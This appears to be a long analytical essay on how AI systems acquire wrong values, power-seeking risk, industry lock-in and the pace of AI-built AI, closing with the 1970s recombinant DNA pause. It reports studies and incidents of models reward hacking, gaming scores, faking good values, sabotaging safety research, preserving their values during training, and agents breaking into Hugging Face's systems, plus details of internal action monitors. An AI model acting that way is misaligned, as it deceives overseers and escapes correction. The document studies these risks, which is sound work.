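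In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from humans, another AI model or an automatic check (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). An automatic check might record whether a computer program passes its tests.

In one common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose one attempt in four passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The three failed attempts are 0.25 below average and become less likely, while the one that passed is 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, even if it passed by cheating.

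Developers can repair a faulty test, change the scoring or go back to a copy of the model from before the trouble began. Each of these takes little work compared with pretraining. Finding the fault is harder, because a model that has learned to cheat well gets excellent scores.

### Wrong scores and wrong lessons

The most familiar way for an AI system to develop the wrong values is through training on a score that rewards the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives simple examples of systems exploiting such scores, which researchers call reward hacking. One system lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it stood the red brick on end and left the blue one alone.

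A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score used to train it is sound, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was useful for opening chests, and the agent came to pursue keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and in new surroundings it stripped the forest. If two goals produce the same behaviour on every training task, they earn the same scores, so the scores can't be used to work out which goal the system has learned.

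These faults need different fixes. A better score would have stopped the agent with the bucket, but it would not have helped with the key collector, whose score was already right. That agent needed training in more varied settings, including some with many keys and few chests. Developers can provide this variety in advance only for situations they have thought of.

All these agents were simple, and "values" may seem too grand a word for a stacking robot. A trick that works on one task becomes worrying if it changes how the system behaves in other situations.

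### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and training on secure code did not cause it.

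Betley's team also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. They presented almost identical flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The two versions differed in the apparent intention behind the code, since someone who slips bad code to an unsuspecting customer is a different sort of character from a teacher who writes it for a lesson.

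Later experiments support this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. They then used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and compared the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong influence. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

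Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Models seem to learn the character during pretraining, and a little bad training later brings it out.

It is still odd that the model does not just learn to write bad code and behave well otherwise. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' explanation that training finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. To be bad on one subject and good on all others, a model must learn an exception as well as a rule.

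The size of the effect varies a lot with the questions researchers ask. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. In one case, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

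Researchers also produced most of these results with concentrated, artificial sets of bad examples. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data had the broad effect only if the model was already slightly misaligned or the training left it somewhat incoherent. The damage is also easy to undo. In their insecure-code experiment, training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. In Collingridge's terms, the mistake is highly correctable if somebody notices it.

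A more realistic worry is that normal reinforcement learning might do the same thing by accident. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it could. They trained models on programming tasks with exploitable scoring and gave them hints about the exploits. Without being trained to, models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, feign good values and sabotage safety research.

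Jose and Stastny independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems and put errors in the tests so that cheating would earn a higher reward than an honest solution. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including scenarios where the model could gain by blackmailing or framing someone. The five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the researchers fixed the tests so that cheating was impossible, training produced no such rise in misalignment.

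MacDiarmid's team had also found a remedy, inoculation prompting, that worked for Jose and Stastny as well. During training, the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but elsewhere it behaves about as well as models that never learned to. This fits with Betley's security course, since cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

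The findings do not all agree. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but not misalignment in general. Cheating probably does lead to other bad behaviour, but researchers do not know how often this happens in ordinary training or which remedies work reliably.

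### How far developers can shape values

Developers also try to state the values they want. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. In constitutional training, a model typically criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the improved versions. Publishing the intended values lets outsiders compare a model's conduct with them, which they could not do if the values existed only in training examples.

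There is much less evidence that such a text produces lasting values. Jose and Stastny describe a study by Khursheed and colleagues, who tried to repair models trained to comply with every request. They trained the models on example conversations based on a constitution, and in some cases also on documents of the kind used in pretraining. Adding the documents did not help. Models trained on both showed more misbehaviour that appears only under particular conditions than models trained on the conversations alone.

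There is better evidence that developers can reduce specific, well-understood faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce such faults themselves. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, devised training methods for small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could run for about half an hour on one chip.

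The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero overall, even if it improved the others.

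For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

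A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to steering frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After 60 hours and over 50 trials, the best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had completed Anthropic's full programme, scored 72%. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, which makes both models, so an outside replication would be valuable. If the result holds up, developers can change some important dispositions of a nearly finished frontier model in a few days.

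All of this depends on having a test for the fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot fix a failure that no one knows how to measure, and that some failures may be too rare to show up in testing or may appear only in tasks that last for days. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Tice and colleagues used even simpler tests, made up of single questions with two possible answers. A model can choose the right answer on such a test and still act differently when it has tools, time and something to gain.

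The main result of *Shallow Beliefs* is a good reason to take this gap seriously. To inoculate a model against misalignment, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed every test of belief. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

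The same technique worked when the researchers used it to link reward hacking with ethical opinions that had no previous connection to it. They conclude that creating a new association is easier than overriding one the model already has. This is awkward for developers because the two cases looked equally successful until further training.

Even agents meant to repair other models sometimes cheated to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Monitors caught these attempts, but the agents made little effort to hide them.

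Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. Tice and colleagues note that some models have acted during training to preserve values they already had. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious things their makers did not intend, but it does not establish that those agents had settled wrong values. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper investigation should determine, among other things, whether anyone can trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning.

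### From wrong values to catastrophe

None of the faults above would kill everyone. The idea connecting them to existential risk is that power would be useful to a capable system with almost any goal. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference would help a system cure diseases or collect keys. Philosophers call power an instrumentally convergent goal because agents with different final aims all have a reason to want it.

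*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compared power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup, whereas an AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to correct it. That resistance is part of the danger, and it is absent when a reactor design or keyboard layout becomes entrenched.

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power. He estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did:

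| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
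| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This gives his estimate of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The original figure partly reflected his doubt about whether anyone would build such systems by 2070. If we now treat it as certain that people will be able to build them and will want to, multiplying his other four numbers gives about 10% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

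Carlsmith gave three reasons for not making a higher estimate. Developers might remove a great deal of power-seeking simply by training hard against every instance they can see. He expected smaller failures to come first and to alarm people. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of the end of human control.

He called the estimates "highly-unstable" and named several ways they could mislead. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the result too low, especially if people forget that the later premises may be more likely if the earlier ones are true. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. But most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which may have made him more alarmed.

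The chain also helps identify where early action could make a difference. The difficulty of building a safe system, compared with an attractive unsafe one, depends on training methods, tests and knowledge of how models work inside. People can improve all three before a particular system exists. If that work cut Carlsmith's 40% for this step to 20%, the total would halve to about 2.6%.

People can also influence the incentives to build AI systems that plan. Carlsmith acknowledged that collections of specialised tools, none of which plans for itself, might do most of the work people want, which would leave less reason to build systems that do plan.

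It is harder to affect whether people become able to build such systems by 2070, though developers have occasionally paused training or withheld a model. The later premises, about damage and recovery, depend heavily on what people do after a system is in use. They can prepare by setting up monitoring and deciding who may shut a system down, but they will have to make the decisive judgements under pressure. The final premise is mainly a moral question about whether a future without human control could still be good, and no safeguard will change the answer.

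### The dispute over power-seeking

Thorstad disputes the inference that AI systems with the wrong values will seek power. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that agents with those goals will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his own aims, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system may likewise have several values that restrain one another.

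He also thinks the word "misaligned" obscures large differences in how wrong a system's values are. A system slightly too fond of situations in which people drink green tea would, strictly speaking, have a wrong value. To threaten humanity, its values would need to be far more wrong, for instance by giving almost no weight to whether humans keep control of their future. In his view, none of the known cases of goal misgeneralisation comes close to that, and many involve very simple systems.

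Thorstad's main evidence that more capable systems will be less prone to such errors comes from language models. Crude instructions are less dangerous if the machine understands what people meant by them. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It proposed sensible research, and when he suggested giving people tumours, it refused for the right moral reasons.

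This argument deals well with the old picture of a literal-minded genie, but it is weaker against the newer experiments. Betley's team made GPT-4o malicious by training it on 6,000 examples of bad code, presumably without erasing its knowledge of what decent people think. The favourable opinions that Jose and Stastny's model expressed were also a poor guide to how it behaved after further training. A model's account of right and wrong shows what it has learned, but developers need to know what it will act on. Even so, Thorstad is right about the scale of the evidence, because playing a villain in answer to odd questions is far short of a sustained plan to take control.

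Mathematical results have not settled the matter either. Thorstad argues that the best-known theorems about power-seeking do not support the strong claim the argument depends on. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which is sympathetic to the worry, proves that under certain conditions a system could pass tests and still have a goal with catastrophic results. It concedes that, on an optimistic reading, this shows only that such goals exist. Estimating how probable they are would require knowing which goals training tends to produce.

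Defenders of the argument had already replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that he finds a lack of support for dangerous power-seeking but does not claim to show that it won't happen. That is accurate, but it only weakly defends the argument, because people who predict a catastrophe have to make it plausible. The paper also argues that most possible goals would give an agent a default tendency to seek power, at least if the agent chooses effective means to its ends.

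*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) responds to the objection that a moderate amount of power is usually enough for an AI system by arguing that this depends on the system's goal. A system that has to book a flight gains nothing from controlling the airline, but more resources always help a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. The paper argues that firms will have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals.

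If so, much of the disagreement is about what developers will choose to build. Goals with a natural stopping point give a system less reason to accumulate power, and developers can decide how open-ended a task to set before training begins. That choice could make a large difference to the risk. If Thorstad persuaded someone to lower Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems to 10%, and they changed nothing else, their total risk estimate would be 1.3%.

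## How much of advanced AI is already settled

Developers decide how open-ended a goal to give an AI system, but they work in an industry that already has a standard design, enormous data centres and customers who expect each model to do more than the last. Some of this would take a decade to change, and some of it changes every few months. Five features matter most here:

| Feature | Who could change it | How fast | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
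|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design: large neural networks shaped by training | Leading developers, if another design performs as well | Years | Yes, at great cost |
| Concentration of computing power in a few companies | Governments, the owners and their investors | Years | Partly |
| Commercial dependence on AI | Customers and investors | Months for one firm, years for an economy | Yes, but the cost is rising |
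| Published weights | The developer, until the moment of publication | Immediately | No |
| Values of the next model | Its developer | Days to months | Usually, if somebody notices the fault and the developer still has control |

These are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these things directly.

### The design and the hardware

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers have since adapted chips, software and training methods to it, so a rival design would start far behind, as did the designs that competed with light-water reactors.

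Another design could still replace the Transformer, which itself replaced an older kind of network within a few years because it gave better results and made good use of the chips people already had. The industry would probably switch again for a design that performed better, but it is much less likely to switch to a safer one that performed worse. Anthropic also observes that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, so the next one could come too late if dangerous systems are close.

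How people use the design has changed faster. In 2023 Anthropic's engineers copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot. By 2026 they handed hours of work to AI agents, which could pass parts of it to other agents. Carlsmith had thought that specialised tools that don't make plans might do most of the useful work, but developers have largely built agents instead. Developers could still limit an agent's tools, permissions or working time without inventing a new kind of network.

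Hardware is harder to change because so much money is going into it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at $720–740 billion. This is roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Some of the companies are spending more than they earn. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

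Much of the future spending is already promised. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports an estimate by Moody's, the credit-rating agency, that the five largest American cloud companies had about $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026, most of which Moody's does not count as debt. About $1 trillion of these commitments was for data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

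Existing chips constrain future choices only briefly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is always less than a year old (1 − 1/3.3). Leases, buildings and power lines last much longer, and Key4biz reports that a new grid connection can take up to ten years in some European centres.

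Almost none of this infrastructure determines what values a model has, because the same data centre can train a well-behaved model or a badly behaved one. But it does make stopping expensive. A company that borrowed to build it needs paying customers, and during a year's pause it would still owe the money while its machines sat idle or did less profitable work.

Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. But that total is about 12% of what the four big spenders plan to spend in 2026 alone. Investors may have more effect than protesters. In a Bank of America survey, reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending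 cut within six months.

Governments could reduce the concentration of computing power by splitting up the companies that own it or by building their own capacity. It is less clear whether they should, because a few very large sites are easier to watch than thousands of small ones but also give a few companies a great deal of power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI starts to accelerate its own development, a small technical lead could become a very large one.

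### Dependence on AI, but on no particular model

Between May and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut spending on AI, and 73% expected to raise it. Cloud revenue also grew in the third quarter, by 48% at Microsoft and by more than 100% at Google, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

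It is less obvious that these customers would suffer badly without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If that is accurate, most firms could give up today's systems without much harm to their output, and investors would lose far more than users.

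Software is the main exception. GitHub, the site where most programmers store their work, recorded about one billion changes to code in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. One Anthropic employee described going about five months without writing any code. People are slow to rebuild skills they stop using, so this kind of dependence may be deeper than the accounts suggest.

Even a firm that relies heavily on AI seldom needs one particular model. After some testing, it can usually send the same requests to a competitor's model or to a newer one from the same developer. The economy is becoming committed to using AI, but individual models remain easy to replace, unlike a railway gauge or a reactor. A developer can therefore withdraw a model with the wrong values without asking its customers to give up AI. Firms could become committed to a single developer, however, if they build their work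 around its agents and give those agents access to everything.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses that control over every copy other people make. It can release a better version later, but nobody has to use it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, and the experiment by Betley's team showed that a small amount of data can be enough to make a model malicious.

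In Collingridge's terms, the control cost of mistakenly publishing a dangerous model is effectively unlimited. Publishing one model does not oblige anyone to publish the next, which limits the damage. An old model may also become less dangerous as defences improve, but this does not help if the model was already capable of permanent harm.

Open models are close behind the leading closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave the two best closed models 53 points in September 2026 and the third-strongest open model 42. Stanford HAI (2026) found that six of the top ten models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had closed weights. Scores don't convert exactly into time, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it put the average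 lag at about three months.

If open models still lag the leading ones by roughly three months, a developer that withholds a dangerous model only briefly delays the point at which someone can download a comparable one. This assumes that the developers of open models keep up and keep publishing. One cautious company's decision therefore matters much less than a decision shared by all the leading companies.

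The case for open weights is also strong. Jose and Stastny could repeat Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment independently because Meta had published the weights of Llama. Without open models, most evidence about how AI systems acquire the wrong values would come from the companies that sell those systems. This argument supports publishing models that are good enough to study but too weak to cause a catastrophe. It gets weaker as the published models become more capable, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to publish.

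### A new model every few months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to R&D World. These releases were two to three months apart, with others in between. The changes from one model to the next can be large. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic reported scores of 24.7% for Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of about 4 points.

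Each new model gives developers a chance to change something, and there is evidence that they can alter some dispositions of a nearly finished model in a few days. For well-understood faults, the next model's values are probably the easiest of the five features to change.

A new version of a model is not always trained from scratch. Developers seldom disclose whether they repeated pretraining or only retrained an existing model. A fault from the pretraining data can survive retraining, as Tice and colleagues found when their models kept different habits after identical post-training. Frequent releases also leave less time to test each model before work starts on its successor.

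Investment in AI makes it harder to stop building it or to build it much more slowly, but the frequent replacement of AI systems makes it easier to change how the next one behaves. People who want to prevent wrong values should therefore have more influence over training and testing than over whether the industry grows at all. This holds only as long as giving systems good values doesn't make them much less capable.

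### AI systems that help build their successors

The largest threat to this advantage is that AI systems now do much of the work of building new ones. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

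Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The code left a lot of room for improvement, so these numbers do not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

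People still seem to contribute most by choosing what to investigate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step 64% of the time. But when the researcher's step had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

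Anthropic published broader figures in September, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, an AI system "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

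About 30,000 agents were doing this work at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. People already supervise little of the research process directly, and they rely on machines to find the cases worth reviewing.

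The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

Anthropic has also reported that it sees no sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. This is reassuring if true, but outsiders cannot easily check it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind it was weak evidence, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown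 University policy centre CSET, says that nearly all the evidence on this subject depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or hardware. Their model is a loop. Research effort makes training methods more efficient, more efficient methods produce more capable models, and those models add to the research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

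- from research effort to efficiency, about 1, since both seem to have tripled each year
- from efficiency to capability, about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score
- from capability back to research effort, almost unknown

The missing number would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

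Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure from the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). The three elasticities then multiply to about 0.56, well below 1.

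But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain was only twofold and came just as late, each added only 9%. So the calculation is good reason to think that AI progress was not yet in self-sustaining acceleration over the period as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

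Several things could still prevent AI self-improvement from amplifying itself. Experiments need computing power, and by one estimate they took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. Researchers may also run short of good data or easy improvements. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the amplification can start before anyone sees progress speed up. If companies share their improvements, the industry can reach that point even when no single company has.

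### Less time, and perhaps inherited faults

Faster AI development would make faults harder to correct, even if the acceleration never became self-sustaining. Suppose developers need six months to discover a subtle fault in a model's values and work out how to fix it. If they build one new model a year, they can fix the fault in the next one. But if they build one every two months, three more models will exist by then, and the faulty model may have helped build each of them.

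A model could affect its successor's values by writing training examples, scoring answers, designing tasks or writing the tests meant to catch faults. Some of these effects may be invisible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for a particular animal and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model or a very similar one. Successive versions from one developer may well meet that condition.

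Liking an animal is harmless, and nobody has shown that a tendency to seek power passes down in this way during ordinary development. The influence can also be good, as when Claude Sonnet 5 removed many faults from an early version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that well-behaved models might find better ways to align their successors, or that the rare faults in today's models might grow more frequent and less understood with each generation. It adds that people may not be able to tell which is happening.

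Researchers could test directly whether a model passes its faults on to its successor. They could plant a fault in one of two otherwise identical models, then have each prepare the training of a successor. If the successors also differed, the fault had passed on, and repeating the test over several generations would show whether it faded or grew. Developers could also publish how long they take to correct a fault after noticing it, along with the time between their models. If new models arrived faster than developers could correct faults, replacing models frequently would no longer give much protection.

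### Disagreement about the time left

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is plenty of time to shape AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and the slow adoption of those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect most of AI's effects to unfold over decades.

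Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that wrong values will lead to catastrophe for a related reason. They expect that a system will have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that its faults should appear in the minor tasks first. They would rely on ordinary controls such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions, and on making society more resilient. They oppose keeping AI in the hands of a few companies because that would create the concentration of power they think people should fear.

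The executives' reports of no effect on productivity fit this account well. Anthropic itself accepts part of it, since greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. But slow adoption in hospitals and banks gives people time only if the danger arises there. AI developers adopt their own systems first and trust them with work on the next model, long before most customers have seen them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so they did harm without being widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a clever system in a laboratory still lacks the money, equipment and human help it would need to overpower anybody. That is a fair point about current systems, though developers keep giving their agents more access.

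At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can give a superhuman system the intended goals using anything like present methods. They want development to stop. Others are less certain but also expect decisive systems soon. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed such fears as "a hoax".

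If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it is misleading that developers can easily retrain today's models, because this works only on systems too weak to resist. Developers would then have to change the basic design, which takes years. Their pessimism goes beyond what experiments on current models can support, since a fault in a small model may be easier or harder to remove than one in a superhuman system. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism has the same weakness, because it assumes that a system's behaviour in minor work reliably predicts its behaviour once it has more power.

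## Engineered biology: attempts to act before the danger exists

Biologists have also had to judge dangers that nobody had yet seen. Several times since 1974, they or their governments have restricted research before any disaster occurred, with mixed results. A pause on one new technique was replaced within a year by rules that most scientists accepted. Americans have argued over another kind of experiment since 2011 and are still rewriting the policy on it.

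### Why design could exceed nature

Influenza in 1918 and HIV each killed tens of millions of people, but natural selection limits how deadly natural pathogens become. It favours traits that help a pathogen spread, and killing people is usually a side effect. A pathogen that kills too fast has less time to reach new hosts, and as Beckstead and Ord point out, one that was deadly and infectious enough would run out of hosts. The limit is loose, because a disease can stay deadly if it spreads long before its victims fall seriously ill, as HIV does.

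Someone who deliberately altered a pathogen would not be bound by this limit and could give it properties that natural selection would be unlikely to produce together or preserve for long. Engineers may also eventually create forms of life that evolution cannot, because evolution works by small changes to organisms that already survive. And a living agent multiplies, so a small release can do as much harm as a large one.

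None of this makes an engineered pandemic likely. Once an engineered organism escapes or is released, natural selection acts on it again, and its descendants may lose the traits its designer added. Beckstead and Ord themselves thought in 2014 that natural pandemics were the greater threat at the time.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and colonised people, and nobody knew. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of work until an international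 meeting could consider them.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to end the pause and let most experiments go ahead, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. For some of the riskier work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated.

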